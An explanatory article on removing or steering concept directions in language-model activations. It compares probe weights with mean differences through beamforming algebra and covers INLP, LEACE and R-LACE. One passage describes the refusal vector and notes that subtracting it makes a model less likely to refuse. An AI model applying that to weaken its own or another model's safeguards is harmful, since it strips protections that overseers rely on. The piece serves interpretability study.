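# Which direction to remove when erasing or steering a concept in a model's activations

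## What does it mean to remove a concept's direction from a model's activations?

Concept removal edits a neural network's internal state so that nobody can read a given property of the input from it, or so that the property no longer affects the network's output. The property might be the sentiment of a film review, the gender of a person in a text or the part of speech of a word. Most methods treat the property as a direction in a high-dimensional space and subtract the state's component along that direction. Researchers also add a vector along the direction, for example to make a model's output more positive or more prone to refusal. Both removal and addition require a direction, and the usual ways of finding one can give different results from the same labelled examples. Engineers face the same disagreement in beamforming, the theory of extracting one signal from the readings of many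 sensors, and the algebra they use helps determine which direction suits which task.

### Activations and directions

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them layer by layer. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called the activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, where d ranges from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones.

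Most work on directions studies the residual stream, as described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position, the stream starts as the token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token. Every attention layer (which moves information between positions) and every MLP layer (which works on each position separately) takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. The activation at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the outputs so far, and an edit to that sum reaches every later layer. No operation on the stream singles out individual coordinates, so rotating the whole space, and the weight matrices with it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore little reason to look for a concept such as sentiment in a single coordinate rather than in a direction that involves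 every coordinate a little.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such a search will succeed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent only some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version is hard to refute, because any feature that lacks a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues want every claim about linear representation to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. That seems right, and it applies to claims about removal too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that even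 when a feature has a direction, that direction can change across layers or languages, and that the directions of different features are rarely exactly perpendicular.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, states the hypothesis using a single vector φ for each concept. Adding φ to an activation should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. The dot product of φ with an activation (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) should measure roughly how strongly the concept is present. These are separate claims, since the direction that is good for measuring a concept could differ from the one that is good for adding it.

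The theoretical case for directions does not obviously close that gap. Parts of a transformer are linear maps, including the final step that turns the last activation into scores for the next token. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that a feature passing through such a map must be represented so that the map can read it in every context. The proof starts from the vector the map uses to read the feature, so it supports a fixed direction for measuring, but it is less clear that it establishes which way activations move when the feature changes. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns against relying on the architecture at all to justify adding a vector. The stream is a sum, but later layers respond nonlinearly to a changed input, so adding a vector v at layer 10 does not simply add v to the activation at layer 20. Whether an edit has the intended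 effect on the output has to be tested experimentally.

### Two directions from the same labels

A linear probe for sentiment is a linear classifier fitted to a model's activations on, say, a few thousand reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". The activations are recorded at one layer, often at the last token. Fitting the probe, commonly by logistic regression, finds a weight vector w and an offset b such that w·h + b is above zero when h is the activation for a positive review and below zero when it is for a negative one, as reliably as the data allow. The points where w·h + b equals zero form a flat boundary between the two classes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes w as the vector perpendicular to this boundary. For a quantity such as a date, the probe is a linear regression instead.

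The mean difference is the average activation for the positive reviews minus the average for the negative reviews, so it needs no fitting. If the examples come in matched pairs, whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out.

The mean difference between two classes can point in a different direction from one that separates them. Consider four made-up activations with two coordinates each, where the positive reviews are at (5, 3) and (−3, −3) and the negative ones are at (3, 3) and (−5, −3). The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate. Its dot products are 10 and −6 with the positive reviews and 6 and −10 with the negative ones, so no threshold separates the classes. The direction w = (0.6, −0.8) does separate them, because its dot product is 0.6 with both positive reviews and −0.6 with both negative ones.

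The reviews differ in something besides sentiment. Each point in the example is a sentiment part, (1, 0) or (−1, 0), plus or minus (4, 3), which could stand for the length of the review. Length changes the activations much more than sentiment does, and partly along the same coordinate. Each class has one long and one short review, so length cancels in the averages, leaving only the effect of sentiment. A classifier scores one review at a time, so length doesn't cancel. Fitting the classifier instead gives w = (0.6, −0.8), which is perpendicular to (4, 3), so length has no effect on the score.

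*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this situation for true and false statements. Logistic regression can miss the truth direction if the statements also vary in a feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it, even when that feature has nothing to do with which statements are true. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes the situation as a shear. In the original cloud of points, the vector perpendicular to the boundary is also the direction of movement between the classes. Slanting the cloud makes the two vectors point in different directions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain that the mean difference ignores how widely the activations scatter within each class, while a good classifier has to account for this scatter.

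The two directions in the example are about 53 degrees apart, but they can be further apart. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector used to read it can be almost perpendicular, but that they must point in similar directions if both have lengths near 1. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses "filter" for the probe's direction and "pattern" for the direction in which the activations move.

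### Deleting, adding and patching

The first step in removing any direction is to scale it to length 1 and call it u. The dot product u·h is then the amount of the activation h that lies along u. For the positive review at h = (5, 3) and the probe's direction u = (0.6, −0.8), which already has length 1, u·h = 0.6.

Deletion subtracts that amount:

h′ = h − (u·h)u = (5, 3) − 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8) = (4.64, 3.48)

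The dot product of the result with u is zero. In a real model, zero may not be the average value of that dot product or a neutral one, so some methods subtract only the deviation from the average. The formula uses u both to measure how much to subtract and as the direction to subtract, but these can be two different vectors.

Addition moves the activation by a chosen amount c:

h′ = h + cu = (5, 3) + 2 × (0.6, −0.8) = (6.2, 1.4), with c = 2

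Researchers call this steering when they do it at runtime to change the model's output. A well-known example in the survey by Barez and colleagues is the refusal vector, the mean difference in activations between prompts a model refuses and matched prompts it complies with. Adding the vector should make refusal more likely, and using a negative c should make it less likely.

Patching replaces the amount along u with the amount that the model has there on some other input. Let g = (−5, −3) be the activation on a negative review, so that u·g = −0.6:

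h′ = h + (u·g − u·h)u = (5, 3) − 1.2 × (0.6, −0.8) = (4.28, 3.96)

Everything perpendicular to u stays the same. If the output shifts towards what the model produces for the negative review, the part along u carries something that affects later layers. Researchers also patch whole activations by replacing h with g, which doesn't require a direction. Patching along a single direction can also be extended to a subspace of several directions.

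Doing all this along the mean difference, scaled to u = (1, 0), gives rather different vectors.

| Edit of h = (5, 3) | Along the probe, u = (0.6, −0.8) | Along the mean difference, u = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | (4.64, 3.48) | (0, 3) |
| Add, c = 2 | (6.2, 1.4) | (7, 3) |
| Patch from g = (−5, −3) | (4.28, 3.96) | (−5, 3) |

Removing the mean-difference direction shifts this review's activations by 5, compared with 0.6 for the probe's direction, because the first coordinate encodes a good deal about length as well as sentiment.

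### Unreadable or unused

Removing a concept can mean making it unreadable, so that no classifier applied to the edited activations can recover it, or making it unused, so that the model's output no longer depends on it. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between forming a representation and using it, and they point out that a successful probe is evidence only that the representation has formed.

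A model can stop using a concept that is still readable from its activations. Suppose an activation is (s, s, t), where s is the sentiment of a review and t is its topic, and the later layers read only the first and third coordinates. Setting the first coordinate to zero keeps sentiment from reaching those layers, but anyone can still read it from the second coordinate.

A model can also still use a concept that has become undetectable at one token position. Suppose the activations at two positions both carry the sentiment, and someone erases it at the last position so thoroughly that no classifier of any kind can detect it there. A later attention layer can copy it back from the other position, so the output depends on sentiment as before.

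If classifiers cannot detect a concept in a model's activations but the model still uses it, the classifiers must be missing information that the model can extract. By the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, the output of a computation cannot hold more information about a concept than its input did. So if no information about the concept remains in anything the rest of the model takes in, the model cannot use it. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces an erasure method of the same name, builds on this argument, provided that the tested classifiers are expressive enough relative to the model. In practice these classifiers are usually linear, and the strongest available guarantee, linear guardedness, covers only linear classifiers, even though the model itself is nonlinear.

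*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that a property must be extractable for a model to use it, but extractability alone does not show that it does. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recover a linguistic property from the activations of models that cannot use it for their task. A layer may retain information from earlier processing, or the property may be correlated with others that matter.

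Which of the two goals matters depends on the application. Fairness work often needs the concept to be unreadable. For example, an organisation that shares text embeddings may not want gender or race to influence decisions based on them. It cannot know what classifiers other people will train, so it has to guard against all of them, or at least all of some broad class. If a single classifier is already in place and will never change, it is enough for that classifier not to respond to the concept.

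Testing what information a model uses is more demanding, because the removal must be both complete and narrow. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove a property such as part of speech from a language model's activations and check whether the model gets worse at predicting words. This result is hard to interpret if the removal leaves traces, which the model may use to predict as well as before, or takes out other information, whose loss may make the predictions worse. They therefore compare each removal with the removal of an equal number of random directions. Separately, they give the correct labels back to the edited model and retrain the later layers to see whether losing the property explains the damage. Barez and colleagues caution that even after clean removal at one place, unchanged performance does not show that the model didn't use the property, since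 it may have a second copy or another way to reach the same answer.

People who want to change a model's behaviour, for instance to make it refuse less or state fewer falsehoods, care about its output. It doesn't matter to them if a probe could still find a trace of the concept, as long as the trace has no effect on the output. They worry about collateral damage, because a stronger edit changes more than the target concept. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure how far an edit shifts the model's next-word predictions on unrelated, neutral sentences, and compare directions only when the shifts are equal.

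All of these people have to choose a vector for u. In the toy example they could choose (0.6, −0.8), since projecting the activations onto it recovers sentiment without error, or (1, 0), the direction in which the activations move when sentiment changes. The deletion formula works with either vector, so they need some other way to decide which one to remove.

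## How does a beamformer separate a signal from interference, and what does that say about probes?

Each sensor in an array of antennas or microphones picks up the wanted signal mixed with other transmissions, echoes and electrical noise. A beamformer is a list of weights, one per sensor, and its output is the weighted sum of the readings. If the weights are well chosen, most of the unwanted part cancels. *Single-trial ERP component analysis using a spatio-temporal LCMV beamformer* (Van Vliet, Chumerin and colleagues, 2016) traces the method to sonar, radar and seismic surveying. Researchers later used it in electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through scalp electrodes, and EEG researchers connected it to linear classifiers.

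### The sensor model

The readings of all the sensors at one moment form a vector x. Ollila, Mestre and Raninen (2025), in *Beamforming design for minimizing the signal power estimation error*, start from the usual model:

x = a s + n

Here s is a single number, the strength of the signal at that moment. The vector a, called the pattern, gives each sensor's response to one unit of signal. The interference n is everything else the sensors measure, and we assume it is uncorrelated with s. Its covariance matrix C has the variance at each sensor on the diagonal and the covariances between pairs of sensors off the diagonal.

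A radio engineer can calculate a from geometry. A wave that arrives at an angle reaches the antennas one after another, and the delays determine how each antenna's reading relates to the next. Each angle has its own a, called the "steering vector" because engineers can point the array at a source by choosing the a for that angle, without moving any antenna. They don't add a to anything, but in work on language models a steering vector is one that researchers add to activations. The two terms often refer to the same vector, because the mean difference is both the usual estimate of a for a yes-or-no concept and a popular vector to add.

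To apply the model to sentiment, let x be an activation minus the overall average, and let s be ½ for a positive review and −½ for a negative one. The average activations of the two classes then differ by a. The interference is everything else that varies between reviews, such as topic, length and phrasing, and C is the covariance within each class.

### Deriving the filter

A filter w gives the output

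w·x = (w·a) s + w·n

To get the signal through at its true strength, the engineer requires w·a = 1. The only error left is w·n, and its variance is wᵀCw. The task is therefore to minimise wᵀCw subject to w·a = 1. (Without the constraint, w = 0 would win.)

The standard tool for minimising under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that multiplies the constraint:

L = ½ wᵀCw − λ(w·a − 1)

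Setting the gradient with respect to w to zero gives Cw = λa, so w = λC⁻¹a. Putting this into the constraint gives λ = 1/(aᵀC⁻¹a), and so

w = C⁻¹a / (aᵀC⁻¹a)

This is the minimum because any other filter that satisfies the constraint lets more interference through. Such a filter equals w + d for some nonzero d with d·a = 0, and its interference power is wᵀCw + 2dᵀCw + dᵀCd. The middle term equals 2λ(d·a), which is zero, and the last term is positive.

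Engineers call this the minimum-variance distortionless response beamformer, or the Capon beamformer. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the pattern's components in directions where the interference is strong and enlarges them where it is weak. The filter therefore points in a different direction from the pattern unless Ca is a multiple of a, as when the interference is uncorrelated across sensors and equally strong at each one. The best filter is then a/‖a‖², the conventional beamformer, which weights each sensor by how strongly it responds to the signal, regardless of how the interference is distributed.

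Engineers often cannot record the interference on its own, so they have only Σ, the covariance of the full readings, which equals C + γaaᵀ, where γ is the variance of s. If they know a, they can use Σ in place of C and get the same filter. Under the constraint w·a = 1, the total output power wᵀΣw equals wᵀCw + γ, and γ does not depend on w, so the filter that minimises wᵀΣw also minimises wᵀCw. Ollila and colleagues get the same result by inverting Σ directly.

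### A worked example

In the four made-up reviews of the previous section, the interference lay along a single line, and a filter perpendicular to that line cancelled all of it. Real interference spreads in every direction. So keep the sentiment pattern a = (2, 0), with class averages at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and equally many reviews in each class, but let the interference be Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.8 between them. C then has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Its inverse has 1/0.36 on the diagonal and −0.8/0.36 off it, so

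C⁻¹a = (2/0.36) × (1, −0.8)

aᵀC⁻¹a = 4/0.36

w = (0.5, −0.4)

The output of this filter averages 0.5 for positive reviews and −0.5 for negative ones, and the remaining interference has a standard deviation of 0.3. A threshold at zero is 1.67 standard deviations from each average, so it classifies about 95% of reviews correctly. The conventional beamformer, (0.5, 0), points along the mean difference. Its output has the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.5, so the threshold is only one standard deviation from each average and classifies about 84% correctly.

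The second coordinate does not respond to sentiment, but it receives almost as much weight as the first because it measures interference. With a correlation of 0.8 and equal variances, the best linear estimate of the interference in x₁ is 0.8 times x₂. Subtracting that estimate leaves the sentiment in x₁ unchanged and cuts the variance of the interference from 1 to 0.36. A phone can clean up a voice in the same way, using a second microphone that picks up mostly street noise.

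Deng, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Covariance Estimation and White Noise Gain for Robust MVDR*, use a general form of this split. Any filter with w·a = 1 is the conventional beamformer plus a vector perpendicular to the pattern. In our example, the two parts are (0.5, 0) and (0, −0.4). The perpendicular part doesn't respond to the signal, so the engineer can use all of it to cancel interference.

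*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the hypothetical example of a surgeon who uses large classifier weights to decide where to cut, and who could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. In another of the paper's examples, the two classes differ only in the first of two channels, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight. The second channel's correlation with the class label is only 0.04, yet using it raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

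They also warn that a filter can give zero weight, or weight of the wrong sign, to a channel with plenty of signal. Small changes to the running example produce both cases. If the pattern were (2, 1.6) with the same interference, the filter would point along (1, 0), so x₂ would have zero weight even though sentiment moves it by 1.6. If the pattern were (2, 1), the filter would point along (1, −0.5), so x₂ would have negative weight even though positive reviews have higher values there. Listing a probe's largest weights is therefore a poor way to find where a concept appears in an activation.

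The filter also changes whenever the interference does. Suppose that in a second set of reviews the pattern is still (2, 0) but the correlation is −0.8. The best filter there points along (1, 0.8), about 77 degrees from the first one. Each filter classifies 95% of its own reviews correctly and about 72% of the other set, whereas the mean difference classifies 84% correctly on both. In simulations with 64 channels and randomly drawn noise covariances, Haufe and colleagues also found that patterns were much more stable than filters. They report the same in practice, even for recordings of one person in one session. Two probes for the same concept can therefore point in very different directions because the surrounding variation differs between datasets, even if the model represents the concept the same way in both.

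### Diagonal loading

A minimum-variance filter can be unreliable when the interference has very little variance in some direction. C⁻¹ greatly amplifies components along that direction, so small errors in the estimates of a or C can cause large errors in the weights. Deng and colleagues assess this risk with the white noise gain, (w·a)²/(w·w), which measures how well a filter suppresses noise that is independent and equally strong at every sensor. Without a safeguard, a minimum-variance filter can have a gain below 1, which means it amplifies this noise.

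The usual remedy is to add a constant ε to every diagonal entry of C before inverting it:

w ∝ (C + εI)⁻¹a

where I is the identity matrix and ∝ means "proportional to". Engineers call this diagonal loading. Deng and colleagues note that it is equivalent to demanding a minimum white noise gain. With ε = 0 the result is the minimum-variance beamformer. As ε grows, the added term swamps C and the filter turns towards the pattern, until in the limit it becomes the conventional beamformer.

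Statisticians call this step ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of w. A least-squares probe with a ridge penalty is thus a loaded beamformer, and the strength of the penalty affects its direction as well as its length. The direction of a logistic-regression probe changes somewhat differently as the penalty grows, but a very strong penalty also turns it towards the mean difference. Reporting a probe's direction without the penalty therefore leaves out part of what determines it.

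In the running example the path looks like this. The last column belongs to the conversion from filters back to patterns, explained further on.

| Loading ε | Filter direction | Angle to the pattern | Accuracy | Pattern recovered from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 95% | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 22° | 92% | (1, 0.24) |
| 3 | (1, −0.2) | 11° | 88% | (1, 0.33) |
| no limit | (1, 0) | 0° | 84% | (1, 0.4) |

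Loading reduces accuracy in this example only because the example uses the true C and the true a. When C and a are estimated, some loading often helps, and engineers usually choose the amount by trial. Deng and colleagues trained a neural network to set the constraint separately for each frequency of a speech recording and to estimate the noise. In simulations with eight microphones, their system improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 11.9 decibels, compared with 10.5 for a conventional design with the best fixed constraint. In a language model, the vectors along the same path are candidate steering vectors, and finding the one that steers best requires experiments.

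### Fisher's discriminant as a beamformer

Linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, chooses the direction w that maximises

(w·δ)² / (wᵀCw)

where δ is the mean difference and C the within-class covariance. The numerator is the squared distance between the class averages after projection onto w, and the denominator is the variance within each class. With a in place of δ, the expression is, up to a constant, the signal-to-noise ratio of a beamformer's output.

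Lecture slides from TU Delft show how to maximise this ratio by whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the interference uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction. With v = C^½w and b = C^−½a, the ratio becomes (v·b)²/(v·v), which is largest when v points along b. In the original coordinates, this means w ∝ C⁻¹a. The filter and the pattern are parallel in the whitened coordinates, so the angle between them in the original coordinates comes entirely from C.

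Fisher's direction C⁻¹δ is therefore, up to scale, the minimum-variance beamformer with the mean difference as its pattern. EEG researchers named this combination the LDA beamformer, after linear discriminant analysis. *The LDA beamformer* (Treder, Porbadnigk and colleagues, 2016) uses it to estimate the time course of event-related potentials, the brain's responses to events such as a sound or a flash. *A spatial LDA beamformer*, a programming tutorial that credits Treder and colleagues, applies the method to magnetic brain recordings of a person who hears beeps on the left or the right. It builds one filter for the average response to left beeps, one for right beeps and one for the difference. The three filters share a covariance matrix and differ only in the pattern.

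Wittevrongel and Van Hulle (2017), in *Spatiotemporal Beamforming*, used such a filter as a classifier. In part of their study, 21 people each watched one of nine targets on a screen while the targets lit up in turn. About 300 milliseconds after the watched target lights up, the brain produces a response called the P300. The pattern was the average recording after the watched target lit up minus the average after another target did. The program then chose the target with the highest beamformer output. Feeding all nine outputs into a further classifier did not improve the results. In earlier work by the same researchers, the beamformer had detected the P300 as well as a tuned linear support vector machine, a standard classifier.

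Most linear probes for language models use logistic regression instead of Fisher's formula, but the two can give the same direction. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance C, the log odds that x belongs to the positive class are δᵀC⁻¹x plus a constant. Logistic regression models the log odds as w·x + b, so with enough data and no penalty, w approaches C⁻¹δ. For other distributions, the directions can differ. A least-squares probe gives Σ⁻¹δ, which is parallel to C⁻¹δ whatever the distribution, for the reason given earlier about the total covariance.

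A consequence of that argument, which Heintz, Francart and Bertrand (2023) prove, is that anyone who knows the difference between the class averages, even without its scale, can compute the exact discriminant direction from unlabelled data. For a language model, a researcher might estimate the mean difference from a few hundred carefully matched prompts and the covariance from a million ordinary activations.

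Using the total covariance Σ is risky, though, if the pattern is wrong. Suppose the matched prompts in the running example give the pattern (2, 1), but the pattern in ordinary text is (2, 0). Combining the wrong pattern with the within-class covariance C still gives a filter that is 93% accurate. With Σ, accuracy falls to 78%, which is worse than using the true mean difference alone. The constraint preserves a signal along (2, 1), so minimising the total output power also cancels part of the real sentiment signal. This problem can't arise when the mean difference and the covariance come from the same labelled examples, because Σ then exactly equals C plus a multiple of δδᵀ.

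### From a filter back to its pattern

A researcher may have a probe's weights but not the labelled data behind them. Haufe and colleagues show how to recover a pattern from the filter and the covariance of the data. One way to derive their formula is to take the output ŝ = w·x and ask what multiple of it best predicts each coordinate of x. Ordinary least squares gives

â = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ) = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

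They prove that this is the only pattern that leaves the remainder, x − âŝ, uncorrelated with the output. The denominator only sets the scale, so the direction is Σw.

For a minimum-variance filter, the formula undoes the inversion of C. Since Σ = C + γaaᵀ, Cw = λa and w·a = 1, Σw equals (λ + γ)a. In the running example γ is 0.25, so Σ matches C except that the variance of x₁ is 2. Multiplying Σ by w = (0.5, −0.4) gives (0.68, 0), and dividing by the output variance of 0.34 gives (2, 0), the original pattern.

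The formula turns any filter, even a poor one, into the pattern of whatever that filter picks up. For w = (1, 0) it gives a vector along (1, 0.4) instead of (1, 0). That filter outputs sentiment mixed with the interference in x₁, and the same interference appears in x₂, so the recovered pattern has a component there too. Haufe and colleagues note that, in general, if noise remains in the output, the channels that carry it will show up in the pattern. They also work out the ridge case, in which the recovered pattern moves away from the mean difference as the penalty increases and ends up proportional to Σδ. The table above shows the same drift. So converting a heavily penalised probe does not give back the mean difference, even though the probe itself points almost exactly along it.

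The conversion adds little for a researcher who has labels, because Haufe and colleagues show that for linear discriminant analysis and ordinary least squares it returns the mean difference. It is more useful for filters found without labels, or for someone else's probe. Brain researchers still use it routinely. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to classifiers of magnetic brain recordings because the raw classifiers can put weight on sources with no relevant signal. Work on image classifiers also uses pattern-based concept vectors.

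### How far the comparison goes

The algebra of beamformers applies unchanged to language-model probes, although nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two under that name. The derivations don't depend on antennas or electrodes. Any set of labelled activations with an invertible within-class covariance C has a mean difference δ and a filter C⁻¹δ that stand in the relation described above, though the interpretation of these vectors is less certain than the algebra.

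The pattern is probably the weakest part. An engineer can calculate a from the positions of the antennas without any data, but the mean difference δ depends on which examples someone labelled. If the positive reviews in a dataset are also longer, δ contains some length as well as sentiment, and the constraint w·δ = 1 preserves the mixture. Van Vliet and colleagues require a filter's output to follow the component of interest and no other structured signal. Their example is a filter for the N400, a brain response related to the meaning of words, which also picks up an earlier response to the look of the letters. A researcher who relied on this filter would wrongly conclude that font size affects the N400. A probe's accuracy on labelled text measures only whether its output follows the label, so a probe with high accuracy may also follow length.

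The sensor model also has one fixed pattern. If sentiment moves activations one way in film reviews and another way in political posts, δ is an average over several patterns and may describe none of them well. If the two classes scatter differently, a single C can't match both. Fisher's formula still gives a filter in these cases, but it may not be the best one, even among linear filters.

Finally, an array does nothing more with its readings once the beamformer has combined them, whereas a model passes each activation on to later layers. The filter w is the best linear filter for an outside observer, but those layers need not use it. Training might push a model towards similar filters, since estimating sentiment accurately can presumably help predict the next word, but this is a conjecture. Beamforming theory also covers only how to estimate s from x. Once engineers have that estimate, they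 have no reason to subtract anything from x and check what someone else could still estimate from the rest.

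## Why can a concept still be read after the probe's own direction is removed?

Deleting a probe's direction leaves the rest of each activation in place. If the average activations for positive and negative reviews still differ, a new linear probe can use that difference to tell them apart.

### What the projection leaves

For a filter w of any length, the deletion formula is

h′ = h − w (w·h)/(w·w)

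The formula is linear, so it applies to the class averages too, and the mean difference δ becomes

δ′ = δ − w (w·δ)/(w·w)

This residue has length ‖δ‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ, so it is zero only if the two vectors are parallel. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reaches the same conclusion from the covariance between the activation and the concept. Projecting out the pattern removes all of that covariance, but projecting out the filter leaves some, and another linear readout can use it to recover the concept.

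In the running example, δ = (2, 0) and w = (0.5, −0.4), so w·δ = 1 and w·w = 0.41. The residue is about (0.78, 0.98). Its length is 1.25, which is 62% of the length of the original difference. All the edited activations lie on a line perpendicular to w. The interference along this line has a standard deviation of 1.33, so a threshold halfway between the class averages is 0.47 standard deviations from each. A refitted probe therefore classifies about 68% of reviews correctly, down from 95% before the edit.

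The edit also puts sentiment into the second coordinate, which the filter used only to cancel interference. Subtracting along w changes that coordinate by a multiple of the filter's output, which contains sentiment.

### Frozen and refitted probes

The original probe gives no sign of any of this. Its dot product with an edited activation is

w·h′ = w·h − (w·w)(w·h)/(w·w) = 0

for every h. A frozen probe thus gives every review the same score and puts all of them in one class, which is right half the time if the classes are equally large. The same cancellation happens for any w, including a random vector that has nothing to do with sentiment. A frozen probe's fall to chance confirms that the code performed the subtraction, but it is no evidence about how much information remains.

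Suppose someone subtracts only 90% of the component along w. The frozen probe's dot products shrink to a tenth of their size, and if its offset b is sizeable, the offset can then determine every classification. But multiplying w by ten restores the original scores exactly. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) gives the general result that, after any invertible linear edit, a readout with new weights and a new offset can reproduce any scores available before. Only an edit that maps some direction to zero can make a concept linearly unreadable, though a fitted probe may have numerical trouble with very small coordinates.

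Frozen probes can mislead in the same way when training, rather than an edit, changes the activations. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe fitted on a base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score fell only to 0.792 when the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, so about half of the apparent loss came from the old probe no longer matching the new activations.

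Refitting requires training only one more probe. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed a single probe direction and found that refitted probes recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. If a refitted probe succeeds on held-out examples, the concept is still linearly readable. Failure is weaker evidence that the concept is gone, since a different kind of probe or more data might succeed.

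### Removing one probe after another

If a refitted probe can still read the concept, an obvious response is to remove its direction as well. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Fit a linear classifier for the concept to the current activations.
2. Project every activation onto the space perpendicular to the classifier's weight vector (its nullspace).
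3. Go back to step 1 with the projected activations, and stop when no new classifier beats a constant guess of the commonest class.

Each new weight vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so n rounds on a yes-or-no concept remove n dimensions, and together they are equivalent to one orthogonal projection.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each word. They labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". A linear classifier recovered the labels with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. The researchers also tried removing ten directions chosen by hand, each the difference between two gendered words, including the "he" and "she" direction that defined the labels. A new classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after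 ten rounds of INLP.

One experiment used 300 classifiers to remove gender from the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, for short biographies. The accuracy of predicting a person's profession from the same activations fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

The residue formula explains why INLP needs so many rounds. Each round removes the best filter for the remaining activations, which is again usually not parallel to the remaining mean difference. For example, three coordinates might respond equally to sentiment, with class averages at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), but have independent Gaussian interference with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2. The best filter gives most of its weight to the least noisy coordinate. Removing that filter leaves the other two mostly intact, and each of them carries as much of the mean difference as the first.

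| Rounds of INLP | Dimensions left | Accuracy of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 81% |
| 2 | 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |

INLP succeeds here only by deleting everything, and this result is not specific to the numbers in the example. With Fisher's formula and exact averages, the first filter is C⁻¹δ, the next lies in the span of C⁻¹δ and C⁻²δ, and each further round adds a higher power of C⁻¹. The residue vanishes only when δ lies in the span of the removed filters. That takes one round for each distinct variance among the interference's principal axes along which δ has some component. In a real model almost every axis has its own variance, so the exact procedure would remove nearly all the dimensions. In practice INLP stops earlier, because the residue eventually becomes too small for a classifier to use.

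*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves that INLP is not optimal for linear regression, though the work began as an attempt to prove that it was. INLP first removes the regression's weight vector, the filter, but the only single direction whose removal defeats every linear regression is the covariance between activations and concept, the pattern. The researchers had no such formula for classification, so they searched for a direction with R-LACE, which trains a projection against a classifier that tries to read the concept from the projected activations.

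On the BERT biographies, a classifier recovered gender with 99.3% accuracy before any edit, and a refitted one still reached 99.0% after one round of INLP. Removing a single R-LACE direction lowered this to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from a constant guess. INLP had to remove about 100 dimensions to do as well, which lowered profession accuracy from 79.1% to 71.9%. After R-LACE, profession accuracy was 78.9%.

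The extra dimensions are a particular problem for amnesic probing, which removes a property and checks whether the model predicts words less well. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the method on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. INLP fits a classifier for each of the 41 syntactic dependency labels in every round, and it used 779 projections to remove them, about as many as the standard BERT model has coordinates. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 4.7%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT relies on dependency labels. Removing 41 directions taken from class averages lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for 41 random directions.

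*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* reports a milder contrast in its two tests, where refitted readouts had balanced accuracies of 0.67 and 0.75 after INLP removed 20 dimensions, compared with 0.89 and 0.93 after 20 random dimensions were removed. Removing a single dimension chosen by LEACE worked slightly better than removing the 20 from INLP.

### The gender direction in GPT-2

The same discrepancy appeared in an informal experiment on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and the experimenter presented it as a mystery. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women, using activations from halfway through the model's 48 layers. After they removed this classifier's direction, a refitted classifier still reached about 90% accuracy, down from 95%, and the model's text hardly changed. The model's ability to use gender suffered only after more than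 five dimensions were removed, which suggested that GPT-2 spreads gender over many dimensions. But removing a single direction found with R-LACE reduced a refitted classifier's accuracy to about 50% and changed the text much more, with the model sometimes writing "she" where "he" was appropriate.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, or about 53 degrees apart. If the R-LACE direction was close to the mean difference, then by the residue formula, removing the classifier's direction left about 80% of that difference in place. This would help explain why a new classifier did almost as well as the old one.

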